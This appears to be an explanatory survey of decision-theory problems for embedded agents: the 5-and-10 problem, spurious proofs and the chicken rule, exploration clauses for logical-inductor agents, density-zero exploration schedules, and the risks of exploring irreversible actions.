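*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes how an agent can avoid an action because it wrongly expects a bad result, and so miss the only feedback that would have corrected the mistake. Agents that aren't logical inductors can have this problem too. *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 post, compares the enforcing trader with a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter about AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI's initial beliefs depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and some choices give a high probability to a world in which the agent goes to hell if it ever departs from one particular string of actions. AIXI then outputs that string and never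 finds out whether the threat was real.

The example of a rich trader biased against the number 10 is an odd one, and William_S, a commenter on Garrabrant's post, asked whether it represents the real difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often use something like worst-case analysis. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question.

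### Small errors divided by small probabilities

The agent can also go wrong without an enforcing trader, because dividing by a small probability magnifies ordinary errors. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, prove a version of this for a different formal account of reasoning with limited time. In their opening example, somebody has to bet on whether the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. Factoring it mentally is too hard, but it is easy to check that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. Combining this with the known frequency of primes among numbers of that size gives a probability of about 22 percent. (The number is in fact 271 × 28,099.)

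Their theory concerns programs that estimate some quantity f for a randomly drawn case x. Roughly, an estimator is optimal, in the sense their theorem uses, if no polynomial-time test can detect a bias in it larger than a small error bound. Now let L be a condition that x may or may not meet, and let D(L) be the probability that it does. One way to estimate f on the assumption that x meets L is to divide two other estimates:

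(estimate of "f if x meets L, and 0 otherwise") / (estimate of the probability that x meets L).

If both estimators are optimal, the ratio (capped to stay within the possible range of f) is also optimal, but its error bound is larger by a factor of 1/D(L). The bound doubles if the condition holds half the time, but it grows a thousandfold if the condition holds one time in a thousand, which may make the guarantee worthless.

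The theorem is about these estimators rather than logical inductors, but a conditional expectation built from an inductor's prices is the same kind of ratio. In the 5-and-10 problem, the numerator for outputting 10 is the expected value of "U_n if the agent outputs 10, and 0 otherwise". Suppose the inductor underestimates this numerator by 0.001 and gets everything else exactly right, including the expectation of 0.5 for outputting 5.

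| Probability of 10 | Estimated numerator | Conditional expectation for 10 (should be 1) | Agent's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.998 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The choice changes when the probability of 10 falls below 0.002. After that the mistake tends to sustain itself, because each time the agent outputs 5, the inductor becomes more confident that it will output 5 next time, and a smaller error in the numerator is then enough to produce the same choice. *Musings on Exploration* points out that the problem is therefore not limited to actions with probability zero. Estimates get steadily less reliable as an action becomes less likely.

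### Agents that search for proofs

In an older form of the 5-and-10 problem, the agent looks for proofs instead of reading prices. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows its own program and the program that determines its payoff. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

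It seems that no such proof should exist. But if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5. The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent will find a proof of it, given enough time.
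2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5.
4. The second half is also true, because "the agent takes the 10" is false and a false statement implies anything.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step in it is logically correct, so the agent could not find a mistake by thinking longer. They add that uncertainty about the situation often doesn't help. An agent that is only 95 percent sure it faces this problem can still apply the same argument to the case where it does.

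In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies agents that look for a provable payoff for each action and then take the action with the highest one. For these agents, the argument works only if the agent knows that its search would find a proof of "if I take the 10, I get 0" before any proof of a different payoff for the 10. Without a condition like this, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the 10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

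Searching for short proofs first can help when the payoff is simply the number on the bill, because "if I take the 10, I get 10" then has a very short proof. But Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs can be short too. If a more complicated program computes the same payoffs, a genuine proof has to work through that program. A spurious proof can skip it, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

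### The chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen describes a remedy that Vladimir Nesov proposed for proof-searching agents. Before the agent looks for payoffs, it checks for each action whether there is a proof that it won't take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

If the axioms prove only true statements, the agent never has to carry out the threat. A proof that it won't take the 10 would make it take the 10, so the axioms would have proved something false. No such proof can exist, so the agent can't derive "if I take the 10, I get 0" by first proving that it won't take the 10. It then runs its ordinary search, finds the correct payoffs and takes the 10.

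Benson-Tilsen also proves that, for one class of agents, nothing else is sure to work. These agents have an oracle that tells them whether any given statement is provable. For each action, they go through a fixed list of possible payoffs and record the first one that is provable. If an agent can prove that it won't take some action, it can prove any payoff for that action, so it records the first payoff on the list. To guarantee the best choice whatever the true payoffs are, the list must begin with a payoff at least as high as any possible outcome. Any action that the agent could prove it won't take would then look unbeatable, much as it does under Nesov's rule.

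This helps to explain a comment on Garrabrant's post by the user cousin_it, who pointed out that agents with such an oracle don't need the chicken rule. The comment suggested that the problem might come from approximating ideal reasoning, not from the ideal itself. But when an agent tries the best payoff first, its search already has the effect of the chicken rule. *Musings on Exploration* likewise treats this as an implicit exploration step.

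Benson-Tilsen has reservations about the rule because it works by deliberately limiting what the agent can know about itself, and an agent able to rewrite its own program might not keep it. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The natural counterpart is to take any action with probability zero, but Benson-Tilsen warned that in one earlier probabilistic framework this might only make the probability infinitesimal.

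A logical inductor has a similar loophole. Conditional probabilities default to 1 when the condition's price is exactly zero, so if the price of "A_n = 10" ever reached zero, the conditional expectation for 10 would be 1 and the agent would output 10. But a price of 1/n² approaches zero without ever reaching it, so the default never applies. A version that works for an inductor needs a threshold above zero, which an exploration step provides.

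### When the agent cannot prove what an action leads to

In reply to cousin_it's comment on Garrabrant's post, Eisenstat agreed that ideas about provability can solve the 5-and-10 problem, taken literally. U_n is defined as A_n/10, so one can easily prove that if A_n is 10, then U_n is 1. A standard logical inductor may take a long time to adjust its prices to such facts, but *Universal Inductors* presents a variant whose prices can obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly on every day, with a price of 1 for everything the deductive process has already proved.

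Once the deductive process has proved the link between A_n and U_n, "A_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" must have the same price. If one costs a millionth of a dollar, so does the other, and their ratio is 1. The conditional expectation of U_n given A_n = 10 is then correct however unlikely that action is, and no trader can keep it too low.

Eisenstat did not think this removed the underlying problem. Agents use an inductor to handle decisions where they can't prove what utility each action leads to with the computing power they have, and must generalize from experience. Garrabrant's example only illustrates what can go wrong in those cases. Eisenstat thought such cases would probably need new ideas, beyond those borrowed from proof-searching agents.

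To see why consistent prices aren't enough, suppose U_n is the output of a very slow program that takes A_n as its input. The deductive process can run this program on the input 10 whatever the agent does, so the inductor can learn from earlier cases that the result is usually 1. Say it is 99.99 percent sure of this on day n, and also 99.99 percent sure that the agent will output 5. The following probabilities are perfectly consistent:

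| | Program returns 1 on input 10 | Program returns 0 on input 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent outputs 5 | 99.99% | 0% |
| Agent outputs 10 | 0% | 0.01% |

The conditional expectation for 10 is zero because the inductor's uncertainty about the program, though tiny, falls entirely on the cases in which the agent outputs 10. Traders can't profit by betting against this estimate unless the agent sometimes outputs 10.

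### Why a higher price is not enough

William_S suggested changing the market rather than the agent's rule. Whenever the agent faced a decision, the inductor would give traders that bet on each action enough extra wealth to keep every action's price above some small ε. This was meant to make the enforcing trader lose its wealth without forcing the agent to take bad actions.

Eisenstat answered that the enforcing trader would lose nothing. Its contracts are void unless the agent outputs 10, and a higher price for "A_n = 10" doesn't change what the agent does. Suppose ε is 0.05. The enforcing trader can hold the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n > 0.9" at 0.0005, so the conditional probability is still 1 percent. If it does the same for the other possible utilities, the agent outputs 5 and the trader gets its money back as before.

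If it continued forever, the subsidy would also stop the market from being a logical inductor. The extra traders would pay at least 5 cents a share for "A_n = 10", which is false every day. Another trader could exploit the market by selling them a share each day and never having to pay out.

In this case, the price floor would keep the division from magnifying an error by more than a factor of 20. But the enforcing trader's error is not small, and only settled bets can correct it.

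Even settled bets may mislead the agent if it takes the action only by accident. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. There is a small chance that a cosmic ray will damage its circuits and send it right, in which case it will probably do other foolish things as well. Bets about going right would occasionally settle, and they would show that going right tends to end badly, but only because the agent was damaged when it did so. The working agent would therefore keep left, even if the right path were better. To learn whether it is, the agent would have to go right sometimes while undamaged, which is the purpose of exploration.

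## Writing an exploration step the inductor cannot anticipate

A working agent will try the actions it normally avoids only if its own program makes it do so. Garrabrant shows how to write such a program for a simple game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. Let W_n be the sentence "the agent wins on day n", and let the utility be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The conditional expectation for an action a is then the conditional probability of winning, P_n(W_n | A_n = a). Under the basic choice rule, an enforcing trader can keep the agent going right forever by holding the conditional probability of winning given left near 0.

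### The amended rule

Fix a small exploration rate ε, such as 0.01. On day n the agent reads the prices and works through three steps:

1. If P_n("A_n = left") < ε, it goes left.
2. Otherwise, if P_n("A_n = right") < ε, it goes right.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation.

The first two steps are the exploration clause, which makes the agent take an action because the market assigns it a very low probability. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same idea: an agent that is too sure of what it will do does something else. The clause works like the chicken rule, but it is triggered by a price below ε instead of a proof that the agent won't take the action.

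The clause is also a weaker form of the program that does the opposite of its own forecast. If ε were 1/2, the first two steps would determine the action in nearly every case, and the agent would go whichever way it thought less likely. With a small ε, the agent acts against its forecast only when the forecast is very confident, and otherwise chooses by expected utility.

### Why the agent settles on left

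To find proofs about agents like this one, Garrabrant told a commenter to assume that a price does not converge as expected, then ask how a trader who can see the prices could make money from the failure. For this agent, the argument has three stages.

The first concerns the price of "A_n = left", which can't keep falling below ε by any fixed margin. Let ε be 0.01 and suppose the price is half a cent on infinitely many days. The agent goes left on every one of those days because of step 1, so a trader can repeatedly buy a share for half a cent and collect a dollar. The same argument applies to "A_n = right" and step 2. (The inductor learns that the two prices add up to about 1, so on late days they can't both be below ε.)

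Left always wins, so the sentence "the agent goes left and loses" is false every day, and its price tends to 0. To get the probability of losing given left, the agent divides this price by the price of "A_n = left", which is now at least about 0.01. If the first price is 0.0001, the result is at most about 1 percent. As the first price tends to 0, so does the result, and the conditional probability of winning given left tends to 1. The conditional probability of winning given right tends to 1/2, provided that the inductor can't predict which days right would win, even assuming that the agent goes right.

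So from some day onwards, left always looks better and step 3 picks it. The agent then goes right only when step 2 applies, so "A_n = right" is true exactly when its own price is below ε. This makes it a paradoxical sentence with threshold ε, and by the Paradox Resistance theorem its price tends to ε. The price of "A_n = left" tends to 1 − ε.

If ε is 0.01, the agent appears to any trader to have a 1 percent chance of going right. Garrabrant describes the agent as going left with probability 1 − ε, but as with other paradoxical sentences, long runs are possible, so the agent may go right many days in a row.

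Each exploration loses the agent half a win on average, so it loses about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 wins a day. It wins about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an agent stuck going right. As the post *density zero exploration* points out, an agent with a fixed ε never gets closer to optimal than this, which is a reason to let the rate fall over time.

### How the enforcing trader goes broke

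The argument above shows that left must eventually look better, however the market starts. We can also trace what happens to an enforcing trader that starts with most of the wealth.

At first the trader holds the conditional probability for left at 0, and step 3 sends the agent right. But now "A_n = left" is the paradoxical sentence. Its price settles near 1 cent, and on about one day in a hundred the price is just below the threshold and the agent goes left. On those days the trader's conditional contracts take effect. The trader has bet that going left loses, but the agent wins, so the trader has to pay.

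Suppose the trader has $100 and loses $1 each day the agent goes left. The trader runs out of money after about 100 explorations, or about 10,000 days. In that time the agent wins about 5,050 times, when it could have won every day. After that, the agent misses only about 50 wins in every 10,000 days.

The trader could lose money more slowly by holding the conditional probability for left just under 0.5, which is enough to keep left looking slightly worse than right. It would then lose a little over 50 cents on each contract instead of a dollar, so its money would last almost twice as long. It can't reduce the loss further without making left the more attractive action. Assuming a fixed loss per exploration also understates the trader's losses. Other traders collect what it loses and can bet that money against it, so it has to stake more and more to hold the price.

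Alternatively, the trader could try to prevent exploration by keeping the price of "A_n = left" slightly above 1 cent. Step 1 would never apply, the agent would never go left, and the contracts would stay void. But the trader would have to keep buying shares in a false sentence, which pay nothing. Even if one share a day were enough, at a little over a cent each, its $100 would run out in just under 10,000 days. If ε shrank quickly enough instead of staying fixed, the trader could afford to do this forever.

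Choosing which days to bet on, for example only even days or only days when some other price is high, doesn't help the trader either. The agent's explorations follow no pattern that a trader can use, so they occur among whatever days the trader picks. *Density zero exploration* concludes that, with a fixed ε, no trader can keep making a good action look bad without losing all its money.

The figure of 10,000 days is only an average. Explorations can come in long runs with long gaps between them, so the trader might last 50,000 days or be ruined within 1,000. The theorems guarantee that it is eventually ruined but do not bound how long that takes.

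### Why a timetable does not work

The inductor can learn a fixed exploration schedule, and then exploration no longer corrects the agent's estimates. This is the problem with the much simpler rule of doing the opposite of what step 3 recommends on days 100, 200, 300 and so on, even though it explores just as often as the rule with ε = 0.01.

Suppose an enforcing trader keeps the agent going right. On day 300 the timetable sends the agent left. The inductor predicts this, so "A_300 = left" costs nearly a dollar and "A_300 = right" costs almost nothing. On day 301 the prices are reversed. The enforcing trader makes no bets on multiples of 100. On all other days its contracts are void, as they were before the agent had a timetable, and the conditional probability for left stays at 0 on those days, even if the agent has already gone left and won a thousand times.

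The estimates are no better on exploration days. On day 300 the conditional expectation for right is a ratio of two tiny prices, and the criterion doesn't require it to be anywhere near the truth. *Predictable Exploration*, a research post, describes the general problem that if the inductor can predict which action the agent will take, the conditional expectations of the other actions may be undefined or bad. According to the post, predictable exploration would otherwise be preferable, because it would show the agent what happens when it takes an action reliably, which matters when other agents predict its behavior.

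Demski and Garrabrant explain the same requirement in terms of learning. An agent that knows it is not about to explore can treat exploration days as a separate case and ignore what happened on them. The logical induction criterion doesn't require an inductor to conclude from day 300 that left would also win on day 301, though a sensible reasoner might, and some inductors would. If the traders can't distinguish an exploration day from an ordinary one, they have to offer the same contracts on both, so the results on exploration days correct the estimates the agent uses on ordinary days.

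### What counts as unpredictable

Whether a sequence looks random depends on who is looking, so Garrabrant and colleagues define pseudorandomness relative to a particular market.

Take a sequence of sentences φ_n that the axioms can all prove or refute. As in the measure of bias, T_n is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false, and the weights w_n pick out some of the days in a way that a trader could compute from the prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every choice of such weights,

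(w_1 × T_1 + … + w_n × T_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) tends to p as n grows.

This means the sentences are true with frequency p on any set of days that a strategy can select using the market's prices. A sequence that alternates between true and false has an overall frequency of 1/2 but fails this test, because a strategy can select only the even days, on which the frequency is either 0 or 1. "Explore today" also fails if the agent explores on a timetable.

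By the Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies theorem, if the sentences φ_n are pseudorandom with frequency p and a program can write them out in polynomial time, then P_n(φ_n) tends to p. If the price stayed well above p on infinitely many days, a trader could pick out those days and sell. Only a fraction p of the sentences it sold would be true, so it would take in more than it paid out.

This definition excludes some sequences that no trader could predict. In the earlier example, where sentences about the same digit come in growing clusters, the overall frequency never settles, so the sequence is not pseudorandom for any p. A second theorem, Learning Varied Pseudorandom Frequencies, covers such cases by testing the sequence only with "patient" weightings. A weighting is patient if, for some deferral function f, its total weight from day n to the later day f(n) never exceeds a fixed constant.

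Suppose the third cluster runs from day 12 to day 111, f(12) is later than day 111, and the constant is 1. A patient weighting can then give each of those hundred days a weight of 0.01 but not 1. The whole cluster counts for at most one observation, which is reasonable because a single digit decides the whole cluster.

The second theorem also lets the frequency change from day to day. Let p_n be the frequency for day n, which may itself depend on the market's prices. If there is some f for which

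[w_1 × (p_1 − T_1) + … + w_n × (p_n − T_n)] / (w_1 + … + w_n) tends to 0

for every patient weighting, then P_n(φ_n) − p_n tends to 0. So the inductor can also learn an exploration rate that changes over time, provided that the explorations stay unpredictable in this sense.

Neither theorem is needed for the exploration clause, because the Paradox Resistance theorem already implies that the price tends to ε. This holds even though explorations that come from self-prediction can occur in runs, so their frequency may never converge. The two theorems matter for agents whose exploration has another source.

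### Three places to get the randomness

The agent could base its exploration on a number that is hard to compute instead of on self-prediction. For example, it could explore on day n if the digits of π at positions 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ + 1 are both 7, which should happen about once in a hundred days. Known methods for finding these digits need at least on the order of 2ⁿ steps, which is more than any trader can run. If there is no shortcut, the exploration is pseudorandom with frequency 0.01, and the inductor learns to price it at 1 cent.

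The agent has to compute the digits before it can act, so they cannot be too hard to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate unpredictable sentences with digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no agent could compute them. An ordinary pseudorandom number generator is too easy to predict, even if it passes every standard statistical test. If it takes n² steps to produce its nth output, a trader with the same starting number can run it to get the same output.

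The third option is a physical device, such as a Geiger counter. If the device is truly random and each day's chance is p, then with probability 1 the resulting sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p. But random results don't fit into the standard construction, because a program must be able to list the axioms behind the deductive process, and no program can list future random results. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that an inductor can instead receive one random bit each day, but they do not develop this version.

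| Source of exploration | Can traders in the agent's market foresee it? | Can a computer with a copy of the agent and unlimited time foresee it? | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction clause | No | Yes, by computing that day's exact prices | The market is a logical inductor |
| Slow digits of π | No, unless there is a shortcut | Yes, by computing the digits | The digits really are hard to predict |
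| Physical randomness | No | No | The device is random and nobody can read it early |

The self-prediction clause needs no assumption about which computations are hard. If an agent instead relied on distant digits of π, and somebody found a fast way to compute them, its exploration would become as predictable as if it followed a timetable. With self-prediction, a trader that finds a way to tell when the agent will explore uses it to bet, and its bets move the price until the method stops working.

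This protection works only against traders. A predictor that uses the market's price as its forecast will give exploration a probability of about ε every day. A predictor that computes the exact price can foresee the exploration, as with Garrabrant's first program, and this takes no more time than running the agent. Only physical randomness can hide the exploration from such a predictor. What the agent learns about Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor can foresee its exploration.

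### An agent that copies what won

Garrabrant also describes a version of the agent that keeps the exploration clause but changes step 3. This agent goes left with probability P_n("A_n = left" | W_n), the probability it assigns to having gone left, supposing that it has won, rather than asking which action makes winning more likely.

A deterministic agent can use self-prediction again to copy a probability. It goes left if the price of "A_n = left" is below the target probability, and right otherwise.

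Let q be the probability of going left. In Garrabrant's game, the probability of winning is q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2. The probability of having gone left, given a win, is therefore 2q/(1 + q).

| Probability of left | Probability of winning | Probability of left, given a win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.947 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Every number in the last column is higher than the one in the first. For example, an agent that goes left half the time should copy a probability of two thirds. The forecast and the action belong to the same day, so q has to match the probability that the agent copies from it, rather than rise gradually over many rounds. The equation q = 2q/(1 + q) has only the solutions 0 and 1. The exploration clause rules out 0 and keeps the price of right from going below ε, so the agent goes left with probability 1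 − ε, as before.

The two versions agree because they make the same comparison. By Bayes' theorem, conditioning on a win raises the probability of "left" exactly when going left makes winning more likely than going right does. The copying agent needs exploration for the same reason as the original. Without it, an agent that never goes left has no wins there to copy and can stay at q = 0.

After Garrabrant presented these programs in a talk, Daniel Filan asked whether the copying version would take longer to converge. Garrabrant guessed that it would take slightly longer, because the copying program is more complicated and the inductor would need more time to form good beliefs about it, but he was not sure.

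### An "awful" clause

At the same talk, Ben Pace objected that the exploration clause seemed awful. He thought it was a shame that an agent could have accurate beliefs only by pretending that it would sometimes do something odd. Garrabrant agreed that it was "awful", but replied that the agent is not pretending, because it really does take those actions with probability ε. Nesov's proof-searching agent, by contrast, never has to carry out its threat as long as its axioms prove only true statements. If the new agent never explored, the sentence "A_n = right" would be false every day but still priced at about ε, and traders could exploit the market by selling that sentence.

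Garrabrant nevertheless considered exploration the best tool then available for stopping an agent from relying on bad estimates of actions it never takes. A commenter on the transcript argued that people rule out most bad actions without trying them because they assume that the world follows simple rules. The universe could be set up to reward a particular person for diving into a sewer, but that person will never find out. An agent that can't assume such rules has to accept some failures to learn.

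*Musings on Exploration* objects that the clause makes the agent's rule awkwardly discontinuous, because the agent maximizes expected utility until a price falls below ε and then does something else. It also argues that an agent able to change its own program would eventually delete the clause, since exploring can lead to disaster. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the agent has a reason to keep the clause if it understands that the clause is what allows it to reason about the actions it doesn't take.

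## How often to explore and what exploring costs

An agent with a fixed exploration rate never stops losing reward to exploration. In Garrabrant's left-or-right game, it loses half a win on average each time it explores, so at ε = 0.01 it loses about 5,000 wins in every million days. The natural remedy is to lower the rate as the agent learns, replacing ε with a rate ε_n for each day n. But if the rate falls in the wrong way, an enforcing trader can again make a good action look bad forever.

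### Two demands on the rate

The share of days on which the agent explores should fall to zero, because otherwise the agent never gets close to the best possible score. But it should still explore infinitely often, because an enforcing trader loses money only when the agent takes the action that the trader has bet against.

| Exploration rate on day n | Expected explorations in a million days | Expected explorations over all days | Expected explorations on days 2, 4, 8, 16, … |
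|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | no limit | no limit |
| 2⁻ⁿ | about 1 | 1 | about 0.3 |
| 1/n | about 14 | no limit | 1 |

A rate of 2⁻ⁿ is too low. The agent would explore about once in total, on average, so an enforcing trader needs only a few dollars to survive. If exploration comes from the self-prediction clause, the trader can prevent it altogether by keeping the price of "A_n = left" just above 2⁻ⁿ. This costs about a dollar over all days, if one share a day is enough.

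An agent that explores with probability 1/n on day n misses only about 7 wins in the first million days, yet its expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without bound. A trader that bets against the good action every day is therefore still ruined eventually. If it starts with $100 and loses $1 at each exploration, it lasts about 10,000 days at ε = 0.01, but more than 10⁴³ days at 1/n.

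The last column of the table shows a worse problem. Suppose the agent faces a special kind of decision on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An enforcing trader can bet on those days only. The agent explores on the kth special day with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the expected number of explorations on these days is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The agent may have learned on the other days that left is better, but the induction criterion doesn't force the inductor to apply that lesson to the special days.

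Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, has a similar gap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent exploring at a rate of 1/t on step t may never learn about features of its surroundings that appear only at exponentially spaced times. Making the rate fall more slowly doesn't solve this, because some features may appear even less often.

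Garrabrant gives a general argument for logical inductors. Take any rate that falls to zero and that a trader can compute quickly. Pick the first day on which the rate is below 1/2, then a later day on which it is below 1/4, then one on which it is below 1/8, and so on. On these days, three traders can keep the agent going right:

- The first trader has most of the money and holds the conditional expectation for left at 0.
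- The second keeps the price of "A_n = left" slightly above the exploration rate, so that the clause never applies.
- The third keeps the conditional expectation for right slightly above 0, so that right looks better.

The agent never goes left on the chosen days, so the first trader's contracts are always void. The second trader buys one share in a false sentence each day, but pays little more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total. The third trader's losses are bounded too, so all three can keep trading forever.

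### The density-zero construction

The first demand therefore has to be stronger. The agent must explore infinitely often on every infinite set of days that a polynomial-time program can pick out. Garrabrant found an exploration rate that meets this demand and still falls to zero.

Give each such set X a weight p(X) greater than zero, with all the weights adding up to 1. A program can do this by listing the programs that provably run in polynomial time and giving each one a share of the weight. If day n is the kth day in X, let X_n be 1/k. If day n is not in X, let X_n be 0. On day n the agent explores with probability

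ε_n = the sum of p(X) × X_n over all the sets X.

In effect, every set has its own 1/k schedule, and the agent follows a weighted mixture of them. Suppose the set of all days has weight 1/2, the even days have weight 1/4, and the powers of two (starting from 2) have weight 1/8. Day 1,024 is the 1,024th day, the 512th even day and the 10th power of two. Ignoring all other sets, the rate on that day is

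1/2 × 1/1,024 + 1/4 × 1/512 + 1/8 × 1/10 ≈ 0.0135.

On day 1,023, which belongs only to the first set, the exploration rate is about 0.0005. The agent explores far more on the day that an enforcing trader could otherwise have exploited.

The strengthened first demand holds because the expected number of explorations on any set X is at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite however small p(X) is. For the second demand, suppose the target is a rate below 1 percent. Some finite collection of sets has more than 99.5 percent of the weight, so all the others together contribute less than 0.5 percent on any day. Each set in the collection contributes less and less over time, so from some day onwards their combined contribution is also below 0.5 percent. The same argument works for any target, so the rate tends to zero, and so does the expected share of days on which the agent explores.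 Researchers call this density-zero exploration.

This is compatible with the argument about quickly computable rates. If a polynomial-time program could compute ε_n, it could pick out an infinite, sparse set of days with an expected total below 1. But under this schedule, the expected total is infinite on every infinite set of days that a polynomial-time program can pick out, so no such program can compute ε_n. To follow this schedule, the agent needs more computing time than the traders have.

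Traders can also choose days by looking at market prices, which may not be computable in polynomial time. A complete version of the construction therefore also has to include sets of days that depend on prices, each with its own 1/k schedule.

The guarantee takes effect extremely slowly. For a set with a weight of one in a million, the construction guarantees one expected exploration only after at least 10^434,000 of the set's days.

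### When results arrive late

If a truly random device supplies the exploration, an infinite expected number of explorations is enough to make the agent explore infinitely often. With the self-prediction clause, a proof must show that the clause applies infinitely often. The obvious proof uses a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores today". If the agent stopped exploring on some set of days, the price on the kth day of that set would stay at or above the exploration rate, which is at least p(X)/k. By selling one share on each of those days, the trader would take in an unlimited amount and pay out nothing after the exploration stopped.

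This works if the market learns quickly whether the agent explored. Suppose instead that the result for day n arrives on day 2ⁿ. A trader that sells every day builds up a growing pile of unsettled shares, each of which might cost it a dollar. Its possible losses have no bound, so its gains don't count as exploitation. If it waits for each result before selling again, it can sell only on days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. At a rate of 1/n, its total income is then

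1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/65,536 + … ≈ 81 cents.

Neither strategy exploits the market, so the proof fails. With a fixed ε of 0.01, the patient trader does exploit the market, because it earns about a cent on each settled share and infinitely many shares settle.

The density-zero construction solves this under the mild condition that, for some deferral function f, the result for day n is always available by day f(n). A trader can then pick out a subset of days, such as 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, in which each day comes after the result for the previous one. This subset is one of the sets X in the construction, so it has its own weight and 1/k schedule. The patient trader now earns at least p(X)/k on the kth of these days, so its total income grows without limit. The agent must therefore explore infinitely often on the subset, and hence on the larger set that contains it.

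Garrabrant and colleagues use the same kind of condition to prove that an inductor with good feedback is unbiased. The condition holds whenever the delay has a computable upper limit. Such a limit exists if the agent's program always finishes, because one can find it by running the program and the deductive process until the result appears.

### Actions that cannot be undone

So far, a bad action has lost the agent only one day's utility. Garrabrant pointed out that even a small exploration rate could be disastrous for an agent that makes many different decisions. Suppose one action destroys the agent permanently, and the agent explores it independently with probability ε_n on each day n.

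| Exploration rate on day n | Chance of surviving 100 days | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0 |
| 1/n, from day 2 | 1% | 0 |
| 2⁻ⁿ | 29% | 29% |

The agent has a chance of surviving forever only at the exploration rate that is too low to ruin an enforcing trader. This conflict is unavoidable when explorations are independent, because if their expected number is infinite, the agent is certain to take the fatal action at some point. The density-zero construction is designed to make that number infinite.

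In *Musings on Exploration*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor makes this the main objection to exploration steps. An agent should not launch a nuclear arsenal, fly downward when it is near the ground, or overwrite its own program with random bits just to learn what happens. Diffractor thinks an agent should explore only if it believes that the action won't lead into an irreversible trap and that the information will be worth more than what the agent loses by exploring. AIXI explores in this way. The usual setting for logical inductors can't represent this trade-off because it scores each day separately, so an agent choosing today's action can't weigh a loss today against better choices later.

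One commenter suggested that exploring might be less dangerous than it looks, because an agent could learn mostly from the explorations of similar but simpler agents. For example, an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same problem. A few agents would still explore fatally. Diffractor replied that an agent might learn faster this way, but the standard rule would make it explore just as often.

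Cohen and colleagues prove that the danger goes beyond explicit exploration steps. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward in any computable environment approaches the best they could achieve from wherever they are. This standard is weak in one respect, since an agent in a trap where no action can ever earn reward still counts as optimal.

They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must then keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried something a hundred times with bad results. There is a computable environment that would have given the same results so far but in which the 101st attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again, and the same reasoning applies after any number of attempts.

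If the agent keeps getting opportunities to do something that has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most 0.99ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows. It can avoid this only if the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach any state in which it is destroyed, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity to get to that point.

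The result also covers Thompson sampling, a method with no separate exploration step. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that keeps a probability for each environment it might be in. The agent draws an environment at random according to these probabilities, acts as if it were certain of that environment for long enough to cover most of the future reward it cares about, and then draws again. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and keeps learning what the best policy does. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the best policy tends to zero. But to bound its regret, the total reward it gives up compared with that policy, they have to assume that it can recover from its mistakes. Without that assumption, the agent may draw the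 wrong environment, act on it, and make a mistake it can't undo.

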